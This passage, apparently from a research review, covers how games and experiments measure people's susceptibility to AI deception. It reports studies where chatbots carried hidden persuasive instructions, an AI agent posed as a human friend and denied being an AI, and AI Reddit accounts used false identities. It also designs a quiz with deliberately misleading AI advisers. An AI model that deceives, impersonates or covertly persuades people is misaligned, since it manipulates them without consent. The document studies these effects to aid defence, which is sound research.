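The tutorial reduced persuasion in all three situations, including the request for a charity donation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may build a general resistance, equivalent to calling every clip fake. They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, but these groups are small and the differences could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI knowledge, but those ratings didn't predict who gave in.

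If the AI in a quiz sometimes argues for the truth, researchers can tell whether players are becoming more discerning or just harder to persuade. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's influence faded mostly when it argued for wrong answers, so players seem to have become more discerning as well as harder to persuade.

### What first rounds and later rounds can measure

A player's first round, before any feedback, is the best evidence a game can provide of how susceptible that player currently is. If there are many players, one judgement from each is enough to estimate overall accuracy. In the audio game, 1,768 first rounds would estimate it with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Some first-round mistakes will come from confusion about the buttons, which an easy practice clip could prevent. Researchers also have to keep the data from people who play once and leave. Müller and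 Choong dropped everyone who played fewer than five rounds, which is sensible for drawing a practice curve but would bias a first-round estimate if early quitters are easier to fool.

Later rounds instead measure trainability, or how well people can do after practice and feedback. A bank could use this measure to decide whether to train its staff, but not to estimate how many of its customers a cloned voice would fool now.

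Pooling all the rounds combines the accuracy of new and practised players into one figure. Of the 35,532 judgements in the 2026 audio game, a quarter came from players' first five rounds and the rest from people who had already had feedback at least five times. The overall accuracy of 68.7% therefore depends partly on how many rounds people chose to play. A more enjoyable game could raise that figure by keeping people playing longer, without making new players any harder to fool.

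Players averaged about 32 rounds in 2021 and 20 in 2026, so beginners probably gave a larger share of the answers in 2026. That can't explain much of the fall in overall accuracy from 72.8% to 68.7%, because experienced players were only about 4 points more accurate than beginners.

Some players may already be trained when they play their first round. The audio game has no accounts, so Müller and Choong can't tell whether some of the people who played in 2026 had also played in 2021. Answers and strategies can also spread between players. The released data give the file name and correct answer for every clip players judged, and all the clips come from public collections or publicly available systems. The researchers behind turingtest.live have published the full instructions they gave their AI witnesses. This openness lets other researchers check the results, but it also lets newcomers study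 before they play. A popular video with tips for beating the bots could reach far more players than either dataset.

Testing newcomers on both old and new clips would help show whether the answers have leaked. They probably have if newcomers do better on old clips than on equally difficult new ones. If later newcomers also do better on new clips than earlier newcomers did, they may have picked up general strategies elsewhere, or a different crowd may have started to play. General strategies are a problem only when players know them and other people don't. Once most of the public has learned to ask a suspicious caller an unexpected question, that habit is part of how susceptible people are, and the game's results should reflect it.

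## Do people behave differently when they expect a trick, and may they be tested unwarned?

Players of a spot-the-fake game know from the first round that some of the clips are fake. In Müller and Choong's audio game, half are. Someone listening to a voicemail at home has had no warning, and nearly every voice they hear is real. Because of this difference, a game's scores could overstate or understate how well people spot fakes in everyday life. To measure the effect directly, researchers have to test people without telling them, which raises the question of consent.

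### What people do when nobody mentions lying

According to truth-default theory, people usually believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true. They consider that someone might be lying only when something makes them suspicious, and a researcher's question can be enough. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), Levine, who developed the theory, gives the example of psychology experiments in which an assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is close to zero.

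People catch many more lies when someone asks them to look. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies that found people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Levine reports that more suspicion raises accuracy on lies and lowers it on truths, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel out. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites a large replication that similarly found trusting people believed more statements but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

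Street (2015), in *ALIED*, argues that people make an educated guess rather than believing by default. When a statement offers few clues, they rely on what they know about the situation, and since most people are honest most of the time, they usually guess "true". Where they expect lies, as police officers often do, they lean towards "false" just as quickly. Street also objects that Levine's theory is hard to test because its list of triggers is open-ended, so almost anything that makes someone suspect a lie can count as a trigger.

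Stel and van Dijk (2021, *Response*) found in their experiments that distrust made people worse at judging both lies and truths. Levine doubts this result because accuracy was far below chance, and he suspects that the few speakers in the experiments were unusual.

If Street is right, a game could make players about as trusting as they normally are by making lies as rare as in everyday life. On Levine's view this wouldn't work, because merely asking "real or fake?" would stop players from trusting by default.

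### What a warning changes

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, randomly divided about 1,100 people in the UK into three groups. Without any warning, one group watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and another watched four of those clips and a well-made deepfake. Afterwards, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they had noticed something out of the ordinary. The deepfake therefore did not detectably increase suspicion, although with groups of this size, an increase of up to about 6 percentage points could have gone undetected.

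The third group watched the same clips as the second, but knew that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, but nearly half picked more than one clip, which counted as wrong. Of those who picked just one, about four in ten chose the deepfake, twice as many as guessing among five clips would produce. So the clip contained clues that some people could use once they were looking for them. But the two groups that saw the deepfake answered different questions, so the experiment can't show exactly how much the warning helped.

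A warning can also change what people believe days later. People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, tested whether a warning weakens this effect. In their first experiment, 220 students read 36 trivia claims, half of them false, and three to six days later rated the same claims mixed with 36 new ones. Only some of the students knew from the start that half the claims were false. Across three experiments, repetition increased belief more than twice as much without this initial warning. A warning just before people rated the claims made no detectable difference.

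Players who know from the start that a chatbot may lie are therefore probably less likely to accept its false claims than people who encounter the same claims in an ordinary chat.

### When fakes are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). In *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020), students compared a face with the photograph on an identity card. Depending on the group, 20%, 50% or 80% of the cards showed someone else. When these cards were rare, students accepted a larger share of them but rejected a smaller share of genuine cards. In the first experiment, with 91 students, response bias changed, but there was no detectable change in sensitivity (d′). In later experiments with less similar photographs of the same person, feedback made the prevalence effect worse.

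*Hacking The Human* reports that attacks in an email task were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of messages. Players should therefore catch a larger share of the fakes in a game where half of the clips are fake than they would if fakes were rare.

Rarity also affects how far anyone can trust a player's verdict. In the 2026 audio game, players called 71.2% of fakes and 35.9% of real clips fake. If *p* is the share of clips that are fake, Bayes' rule gives the share of clips called fake that really are:

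0.712*p* / (0.712*p* + 0.359(1 − *p*))

Suppose 100 clips in 10,000 are fake. Players would catch 71 of them, but they would also call 3,554 of the 9,900 real clips fake. Only 71 of their 3,625 accusations, or about 2%, would be right.

| Share of clips that are fake | Clips called fake that are fake | Clips accepted as real that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 31% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
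| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

This calculation assumes that players would still reject a third of real voices even if fakes were rare, which is unlikely. But being less suspicious wouldn't help much. With the same sensitivity, someone who rejected only 1% of real clips would catch about 8% of fakes, and only about 7% of the clips they rejected would be fake.

How suspicious a listener should be also depends on what each mistake costs. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a listener should answer "fake" only if the evidence is stronger than this threshold:

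((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fake)

Whether a listener should call a clip fake depends on how many times more likely a fake is than a real clip to give the same impression. If half the clips are fake and missing a fake is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for this ratio is 1. If only one clip in 100 is fake, the threshold rises to 99, and someone who can tell fakes from real clips only as well as the players should accept practically every clip as real. If missing a fake is also 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold returns to 1. The level of suspicion that suits a game might therefore also suit an employee who handles large bank transfers, but it would be far too high for someone listening to the radio.

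### Is the score too low or too high?

A game's score is not necessarily a lower bound on how many fakes would fool people who aren't looking for them. Even if 29% fool players who are looking, the share could be lower outside the game, because players differ in more than having been warned. They also have less at stake. A player who misjudges a clip loses a point at most, so they may hurry, guess or choose the funnier answer. An employee about to transfer €50,000 has good reason to listen again or call back. Levine also argues that people detect lies much better when they can check facts and consider motives, which players can't do with isolated clips.

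Suppose a cloned voice fools 20% of attentive people who expect fakes and 60% of people who don't. If 30% of players answer at random, and so are wrong half the time, the game's score will be 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%, or 29%. This is too low for the unwarned public and too high for bank staff who are alert after fraud training. The score alone doesn't show whether it is too low or too high for a given group.

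### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. The stealth version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Other participants used an ordinary version for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

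The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason for the gap is that the hidden message came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the group never encountered the message. It was also brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people the message reached, its effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

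Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main reason the effect was small. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favourably to a random half of the participants. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the shift over the eight weeks. The comparison is rough because the subject was different, but it suggests that hidden persuasion can work when people actually have the conversation.

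Recognising an attempt at persuasion didn't protect people much either. Participants found it far more obvious that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet it moved them much further. A change-my-mind game may therefore reasonably estimate what happens once someone starts arguing with an AI, even though players know its aim. But it can't show how often such arguments start. If only 5% of people had a conversation that moved their opinion by 21 points, average opinion would move by about 1 point.

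Even the stealth group had some warning, because the consent process mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information. They were also paid to use the chatbot and knew they were in a study.

### A week of texting with a hidden AI

A human-or-machine game has the opposite problem, because the announcement can give away much of the answer. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals spend weeks befriending someone by text before urging them to invest in a fraudulent scheme. The researchers simulated the friendship stage. Participants agreed to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week, believing that both were people. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old models. It made typing mistakes, paused before replying and denied being an AI.

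On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% (ten people) installed it for the AI and 18% (four) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more. It was more attentive, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

This is weak evidence that AI would outperform real scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, the two partners recommended different apps, and installing a free app is much less risky than investing savings. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled also left before the end. The study is more useful for showing what a test can reveal when participants aren't warned.

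Some participants briefly suspected the AI during the week, but nearly all of them decided it was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the feeling, after learning an answer, that it was obvious all along. Hindsight bias could explain why people felt sure, but not why so many were right, since only about 11 would have been right by guessing. The conversations must have contained clues that participants noticed or could recall, but hadn't used.

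If the same people had played an announced game that asked which partner was the AI, their answers could have suggested that the AI fooled only 9% of them. Yet it had kept up a week-long friendship with people who mostly believed it was human. The announced game would have measured how well they could identify an AI when they knew one was present, which is weak evidence of whether they would have suspected one unprompted.

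### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich went further by testing people who hadn't agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Neither the users nor the moderators knew, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

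The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. The moderators told the forum's users in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people who hadn't consented, sometimes on painful subjects and with false life stories. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving the forum's users.

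The researchers replied that telling users would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such comments could be. They said one of them had read every comment before posting it, to prevent harm. The university's ethics commission had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish.

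The Reddit researchers' defence is strongest on realism. Participants in Gressel and colleagues' study had agreed to talk every day, which made it artificial in a way that the Reddit experiment wasn't. But r/changemyview isn't ordinary life either, because its users ask strangers to argue with them. The researchers measured persuasion by counting "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. In a draft, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. But users may also award deltas simply for good arguments, and posts weren't randomly assigned to a person or an AI. Hiding the experiment therefore didn't produce a clear measure of how much AI changes opinions, and a debate site that recruited willing users could have answered much the same question.

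### What different kinds of consent cost

Partial disclosure is one of several options between announcing every trick and telling people nothing. Participants learn the general subject and the main risks, but not the detail that would change their behaviour. Velez and colleagues mentioned persuasion without naming the topic or saying that the chatbot might have hidden instructions. The comparison between groups stays fair because everyone reads the same information. But the notice may make everyone a little more alert than usual, so the effect could be smaller than it would be without one.

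Participants can also consent to unspecified deception, meaning they agree that researchers will hide or misstate something until the end. In Gressel and colleagues' study, participants knew that the researchers couldn't disclose everything in advance, but they didn't know that one partner was an AI. Such consent respects people's choice better than secrecy does, but some participants will spend the study looking for the trick. People who most dislike being deceived may also refuse to take part, and they may be harder to fool than those who agree.

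Debriefing, which means explaining afterwards what the researchers hid, is especially difficult in a public game because many players leave early and never see the explanation. Those who do see it can post the secret online, which warns later players. Letting players delete their data, as Gressel and colleagues did, may also change the result. Suppose an AI fools 400 of 1,000 players, and a quarter of those 400 are embarrassed enough to delete their data. If nobody else does, the measured rate falls from 40% to 33%. Researchers should still offer the choice and report how many people used it.

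A debriefing also has to be specific. A general warning given late had no effect in Jalbert and colleagues' experiments, so a final message that "some claims were false" may do little to undo their effect. Lewis and colleagues told viewers which video was the deepfake.

Even a careful debriefing can hurt participants. One of Gressel and colleagues' participants wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". Their ethics board had approved the deception because it judged that the risk was no greater than that of everyday messaging, that the study couldn't work without deception, and that participants would get an immediate explanation. The researchers also screened people for severe distress and checked the chats twice a day.

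Those are reasonable conditions for an unwarned test, but an anonymous website can rarely meet them all. If players have agreed to some deception, it is easy to justify not telling them which of several harmless videos is fake. But a study that lets people befriend an AI for a week without knowing it is one needs a small, supervised group whom the researchers can contact afterwards.

### Risks in a game open to anyone

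Schrier (2021) argues in *The Ethics of Citizen Science and Knowledge Games* that current guidelines may not fully cover how public games use people's data and work, and notes that a game may raise different ethical questions in a primary school than in an online gaming community. Müller and Choong judged that their audio game didn't need formal ethical review because it was voluntary and anonymous and used public recordings. Their reasoning is plausible for a game in which players judge short clips, but it wouldn't justify skipping review for one in which strangers chat or an AI tries to change players' beliefs.

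Children can't consent to deception in the way adults can, and a site without accounts can't tell who is playing. Asking for an age helps only if players answer honestly. Stricter age checks would require more personal data and deter some adults, making the players less representative.

Chat games also allow players to abuse one another. A short time limit reduces the opportunity, and filters can block insults, but filtering changes the test because commercial chatbots seldom swear, so a player may rely on rudeness as a sign that a partner is human. Filters may also miss slow manipulation. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly detected the scam, because the messages looked friendly.

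Players may reveal private information too, especially when they are trying to prove they are human. A story about a divorce or an illness can identify someone even after researchers remove the name. Patterns of answers can also help identify players when combined with personal details, so Müller and Choong left age, computing skill and native language out of their released data. A chat game should release much less than it records, for example by publishing verdicts and timings but restricting access to the conversations.

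The data could also help people build more deceptive systems. Müller and Choong's dataset shows which voice systems and individual clips fooled players. A developer could use it to train a program that predicts whether a voice will sound real, then adjust new voices until they pass. Anyone could make even more direct use of the published instructions for the AI witnesses on turingtest.live, the public Turing test.

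Criminals have a reason to use such findings. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations, and all said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The team withheld their agent's code and full instructions from the public, but let verified researchers request the code. This makes their work harder to check than Müller and Choong's. Publishing results about voices already on sale probably helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The case for restricting access is stronger when a game reveals new instructions that make an ordinary chatbot much more deceptive, because anyone could copy them into another chatbot within minutes.

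## How should a public game be designed to give a valid answer?

Suppose a team wants to know which of two AI systems, A and B, misleads people more often. It builds a public quiz game in which an AI adviser sometimes argues for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. The design below starts from Liu and colleagues' quiz and adds what an unsupervised game needs.

### The question and the game

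The player answers ten questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, the player chats with the adviser for up to 90 seconds, then picks an answer and marks how likely it is to be right, from 50% to 100%. The start page tells players that the adviser is an AI and may give bad advice. Hiding that the adviser is an AI would gain little, because 94% of the people who talked with GPT-5 in one experiment by Jones and colleagues realized it was an AI.

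The estimand is the difference between the share of the game's questions that first-time adult players get wrong when system A argues for the wrong answer and the share they get wrong when system B does.

People would make some of those mistakes whatever the adviser said. These should be equally common in both groups, so they cancel out in the difference.

The estimand specifies the game's questions because the result depends heavily on them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 succeeded 84% of the time when students were unsure of their first answer, but 42% of the time when they had been right and about 95% confident. A team could therefore change its headline figure substantially by choosing different questions. In this game, the software draws questions at random from the same bank of 200 for every player, and the team reports results for easy and hard questions separately.

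### Who gets which adviser

After one practice question, the software assigns each player at random to a group:

| Group | Players who finish | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| System A, mixed | 1,700 | Argues for the wrong answer in 3, 5 or 7 of the ten rounds |
| System B, mixed | 1,700 | Same as for system A |
| System A, honest | 300 | Always argues for the right answer |
| System B, honest | 300 | Always argues for the right answer |
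| One-line hint | 400 | Names an answer without arguing, with the same mix of right and wrong |
| No adviser | 400 | None |

Each player keeps the same system for all ten rounds. If players switched between A and B, catching A in a lie could make them doubt B. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after rounds in which people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Part of that drop may be because people who catch lies are less compliant to begin with, but the risk is large enough that the design should avoid it.

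If a player's answers to misleading advice have a correlation of 0.2, assigning each player only one system means the comparison needs more than twice as many judgements as it would if each player used both. A public game can collect the extra judgements more easily than a laboratory can.

The number of misleading rounds varies so that players can't use it to work out when to trust the adviser. If it were always five, someone who had already spotted five lies could trust the adviser for the rest of the game, and a popular video could teach other players to do the same. Varying the number also lets researchers test whether people are easier to fool when lies are rare.

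Players in the mixed groups may become wary and reject correct answers too. Comparing them with the honest groups, whose adviser never lies, measures how much lying damages trust in good advice. The comparison also shows whether the system that fools fewer people is just less convincing in general.

The group with no adviser shows how often people get each question wrong by themselves. Without such a group, researchers could easily assume that an adviser people liked had also influenced them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking with an AI, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice detectably changed what they gave. The study had only about 140 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third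 of a standard deviation.

The one-line hint is the weak baseline. Some players will accept any answer shown on the screen, and without a baseline the team would attribute those mistakes to the AI's arguments. After a conversation, 42% of students in Jones and colleagues' study gave up a right answer they had been confident about. When a bare statement of the supposedly correct answer replaced the conversation, 17% still did, so a good share of the effect did not require an argument.

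A simple baseline can outperform a chatbot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared a Google model with cards of one-sided information. In a task about food supplements, one version of the chatbot was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

Each player's odds of entering each group stay fixed while the game runs. If the game favoured whichever system was ahead, as the public Turing test in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* did, the other could have too few games for a fair comparison.

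### Instructions, versions and advisers that give up

Both systems get the same instructions, because wording can change how a model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a hidden goal, either alone or with instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy, so counting manipulative phrases in the transcripts can't replace measuring what players believe.

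The team also has to decide what to do when an AI adviser concedes that the answer it was told to defend is false. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, this happened in 8% of the conversations in which advisers were supposed to defend a false answer. GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time on a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Among people who had disagreed with the adviser, its success rate was 71% when it didn't concede and 8% when it did.

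The main analysis should keep all the conversations in which an adviser admitted the truth, since a system that does so under questioning misleads fewer people. The advisers gave up more often when people disagreed with them, so dropping these conversations would remove many of the players who resisted and make the system look more deceptive than it was. The team can report the rate of concessions separately.

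Each system should run on a fixed, dated version with the same settings until the last player finishes. If a company updates a model partway through, the team's results will be an average across two systems. A company may also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 before the last of Jones and colleagues' four experiments. The researchers switched to GPT-5, which never conceded in 702 conversations, but they had also removed the questions that caused most of the concessions, so the result can't be attributed to the new model alone.

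### Keeping the answers until the end

Players don't find out whether they were right until they have finished all ten questions. This makes the game less satisfying, but telling them sooner would change what it measures.

Jones and colleagues tested this directly by randomly deciding which students got feedback after each conversation. An adviser argued for the right answer four times or the wrong answer four times, and then tried to talk the student out of a correct answer. The table shows how often it succeeded:

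| Adviser's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback trusted the adviser that had been right and doubted the one that had been wrong, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they got none. A game that gave feedback every round would therefore measure both how much people are fooled and how quickly they learn from the feedback. It would also favor whichever system happened to be honest in the early rounds.

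The main analysis uses only each player's first session, for much the same reason. After seeing the answers, players can play as many more rounds as they like with immediate feedback. Those rounds are useful for studying learning, but the team should keep them in a separate dataset.

### Points that don't reward distrust

Giving players points for catching the AI in a lie would distort how they play. If a correct accusation earns ten points and a false one loses none, the best strategy is to accuse the AI every time. Even with a penalty for false accusations, players would spend the game looking for lies, which few people do when they ask a chatbot a question.

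Points for a correct final answer work better. In the mixed groups of Liu and colleagues' quiz, the adviser lied half the time on average, so a player who always chose the opposite of its answer would be right about half the time. A player who ignored it would be right about 70% of the time, as people working alone were. If half of Claude's advice was misleading, its listeners averaged 69%, so players have almost nothing to gain by ignoring the adviser. They might still ignore it to save time, so the software should show the adviser's first message before it accepts an answer.

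Confidence matters as well, because a player who is 55% sure of a false answer is less deceived than one who is 95% sure. The Brier score gives players a reason to report their confidence honestly. If *p* is the stated chance of being right, and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is:

penalty = (*p* − *o*)²

A player who reports a probability *p* of being right, when the real chance is *q*, has an expected penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence increases the expected penalty.

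If the game awards 100 × (1 − penalty) points per question, a player with a 70% chance of being right will score, on average, 79 points for saying 70%, 75 for saying 50% and 70 for saying 100%. Players therefore lose points on average by understating or overstating their confidence.

A leaderboard can remove the incentive to report confidence honestly. If only the top player wins something, it makes sense to claim 100% every time and hope to get lucky. One remedy is to pick one of the player's questions at random and use its score as the chance of winning a small prize, so that 79 points means a 79% chance. Honest reporting is then the best strategy whether or not the player likes taking risks.

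### How many players the game needs

The team wants to be able to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, say 50% fooled by one system and 53% by the other. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number of independent judgements needed for each system is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives about 4,360. Only rounds with misleading advice count towards it.

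Judgements from one player aren't independent, because a trusting player tends to be fooled repeatedly. If each player supplies *m* judgements and any two judgements from the same player have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of judgements required rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five misleading rounds per player and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and the game needs about 6,100 judgements per system, from 1,220 players.

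A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, the rate at which people followed Claude's misleading advice had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, whereas independent answers would have produced about 24. The extra spread implies a correlation of a little over 0.2. At 0.2, the game needs 1,570 players per system, and 1,700 is safer because some players get only three misleading rounds.

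Ten rounds may be too many for players who can quit at any time. Cutting the game to five rounds would halve the misleading rounds per player, but would raise the number of players needed only from 1,570 to about 2,270. A team that finds many players leaving around round six should probably use the shorter game.

The number of questions also affects the precision of the comparison. Suppose system A is much better than system B at defending false answers about physics but worse on history, so the gap between them varies across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 questions, the choice of questions alone would add a standard error of 2.2 points to the comparison, and adding players would not reduce it. With 200 questions, this error would fall to 0.7 points.

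A change-my-mind game needs 2,450 people per group to detect a shift of 2 points on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25. If players also give their opinion beforehand and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 880 per group are enough.

These figures cover only players who finish, so the team should also report how many players it assigned to each group and how many remained after each round. Assigning players after the practice question helps, because people who leave at the start page or can't work the buttons never enter a group. The team can also compare A and B using only the first round, when almost nobody has left. About 850 players per system would get misleading advice in that round, so the difference would have a standard error of 2.4 points. That is too imprecise to detect a 3-point gap but precise enough to reveal a large distortion from drop-out.

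### Comparing one year with the next

If the team runs the game again a year later with a new system, C, the players will be different and may know more about AI. The team needs to keep something the same in both runs to tell whether a change in the results comes from the players or the systems.

One answer is an anchor system, an older model that plays in every edition. The team should be able to download and keep its weights, so that no company can withdraw it. Suppose the anchor fools players 50% of the time in the first year and 46% in the second, while A scores 53% in the first year and C scores 53% in the second. Although A and C have the same score, A beat the anchor by 3 points and C beat it by 7, so C is probably better at misleading people, and the second year's players are probably harder to fool. This assumes that whatever made players warier of the anchor had the same effect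 on how they judged C, which would be false if the public had learned to recognise the older model's style.

Anchor questions do the same job for the quiz. About 30 of the 200 questions are repeated every year with the same wording. The answers could leak, because every player sees them at the end. To detect this, the team can show half of the anchor questions to everyone and the other half to only one player in fifty. If people with no adviser get better at the widely shown half but not at the rarely shown half, the answers have leaked, and the team should base its comparison on the rarely shown questions.

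### A bridging sample

The design so far covers only people who chose to play. To estimate how many people in the wider population a system would mislead, the team also needs a bridging sample drawn from that population. It could pick home addresses at random, invite the residents by post and pay them to play the same game, with the same random assignment to groups.

How large this sample should be depends on whether the team wants to check how often each system fools people or which system fools more of them. If 300 people play with each system, the share fooled by either one has a standard error of about 1.8 points. That is enough to show that the volunteers are, say, 7 points harder to fool than the public. But the difference between A and B would have a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too large to confirm a 3-point gap. With 1,500 people per system, that standard error falls to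 1.1 points, and the sample could confirm the gap.

*Citizen Social Lab* (2018) repeated a game about predicting a financial market with groups of 283, 37 and 20 people, and found that the groups used mostly similar strategies. This is encouraging, but none of the groups was a random sample of the public, and with only 20 or 37 people in two of them, only large differences would have shown up.

One way to combine the two samples is a weighted average. The weight that gives the smallest expected error is:

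weight on volunteers = *s* / (*s* + *v* + *b*²)

Here *s* and *v* are the squared standard errors of the bridging sample and the volunteers, and *b* is the volunteers' bias. Suppose system A fools 52% of the bridging sample, with a standard error of 1.8, and 45% of the volunteers, with a standard error of 0.8. The bias is about 7 points, so the 1,700 volunteers get a weight of roughly 6% and add almost nothing to the combined estimate of 51.6%.

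If the two results were only a point apart, the formula would give the volunteers most of the weight. That would be risky because, with samples of this size, the observed gap could easily be 1 point even if the true bias were 4 points. Using the bridging sample alone is safer for a headline figure about the public.

Volunteers are more useful when there are many systems to compare. They could play with all twenty, for example, while the bridging sample plays with only three. If the volunteers are about 7 points harder to fool on all three, the team can reasonably add 7 points to the volunteers' results for the other seventeen. If the gap is 2 points for one system and 12 for another, no single correction will work, and the team would have to test each system on the public separately.

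When the samples disagree, the team can first check whether both groups were trying, since people who play for a fee may click through faster than volunteers. If the bridging sample also does worse on very easy questions without an adviser, some of the gap comes from carelessness rather than susceptibility. Next, the team can reweight the volunteers by age, education and use of chatbots. If that closes the gap, those traits probably explain it, and future editions may need a smaller bridging sample. If it doesn't, the volunteers differ from the bridging sample in some way the team didn't record.

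The most serious disagreement would be if A fooled more of the volunteers but B fooled more of the public, because the team's ranking would then hold only for its own players.

A bridging sample also represents only the country it comes from. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in Britain, the United States and India, and found a significant difference in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries.

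### Trying the game on simulated players

Before launch, the team can find confusing questions cheaply by having language models try the game in the roles of different people. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for surveys. The tool invents 50 participants, records their reasoning as they answer, and looks for questions that they interpret differently.

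One draft survey asked how often people had come across AI-made content in the past month. A simulated participant who knew little about AI answered "Not sure", while one who knew a lot answered "Often" because they would be better at spotting it. Like many public AI games, the question did not separate how much AI content people had seen from how much they could recognise.

Hazra and colleagues rated the tool's criticisms of this survey at 2.44 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.53 for criticisms from a human pilot. The pilot was a weak comparison, however, because it recruited only six people. Criticisms from a chatbot asked to review the survey scored 2.31, which wasn't significantly worse than the tool's score, although the simulated participants revealed many more of the serious problems.

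This does not show that simulated players can predict how many real ones an AI will fool. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether models could reproduce people's decisions to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. The best of the larger models they tested was off from the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as law and mathematics, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given an average error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu used open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and today's best models may do better. But errors of this size are too large for a game that needs to detect a 3-point gap.

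*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated people changed their minds more often than real people and in smaller steps. Simulated people can also affect the adviser's behaviour. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

The team should use simulated players to fix the wording and find broken buttons, then run a pilot with one or two hundred real volunteers. Only real people can show how many will finish, how long they chat, and how strongly each player's answers correlate with one another.

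### What to write down in advance and what to publish

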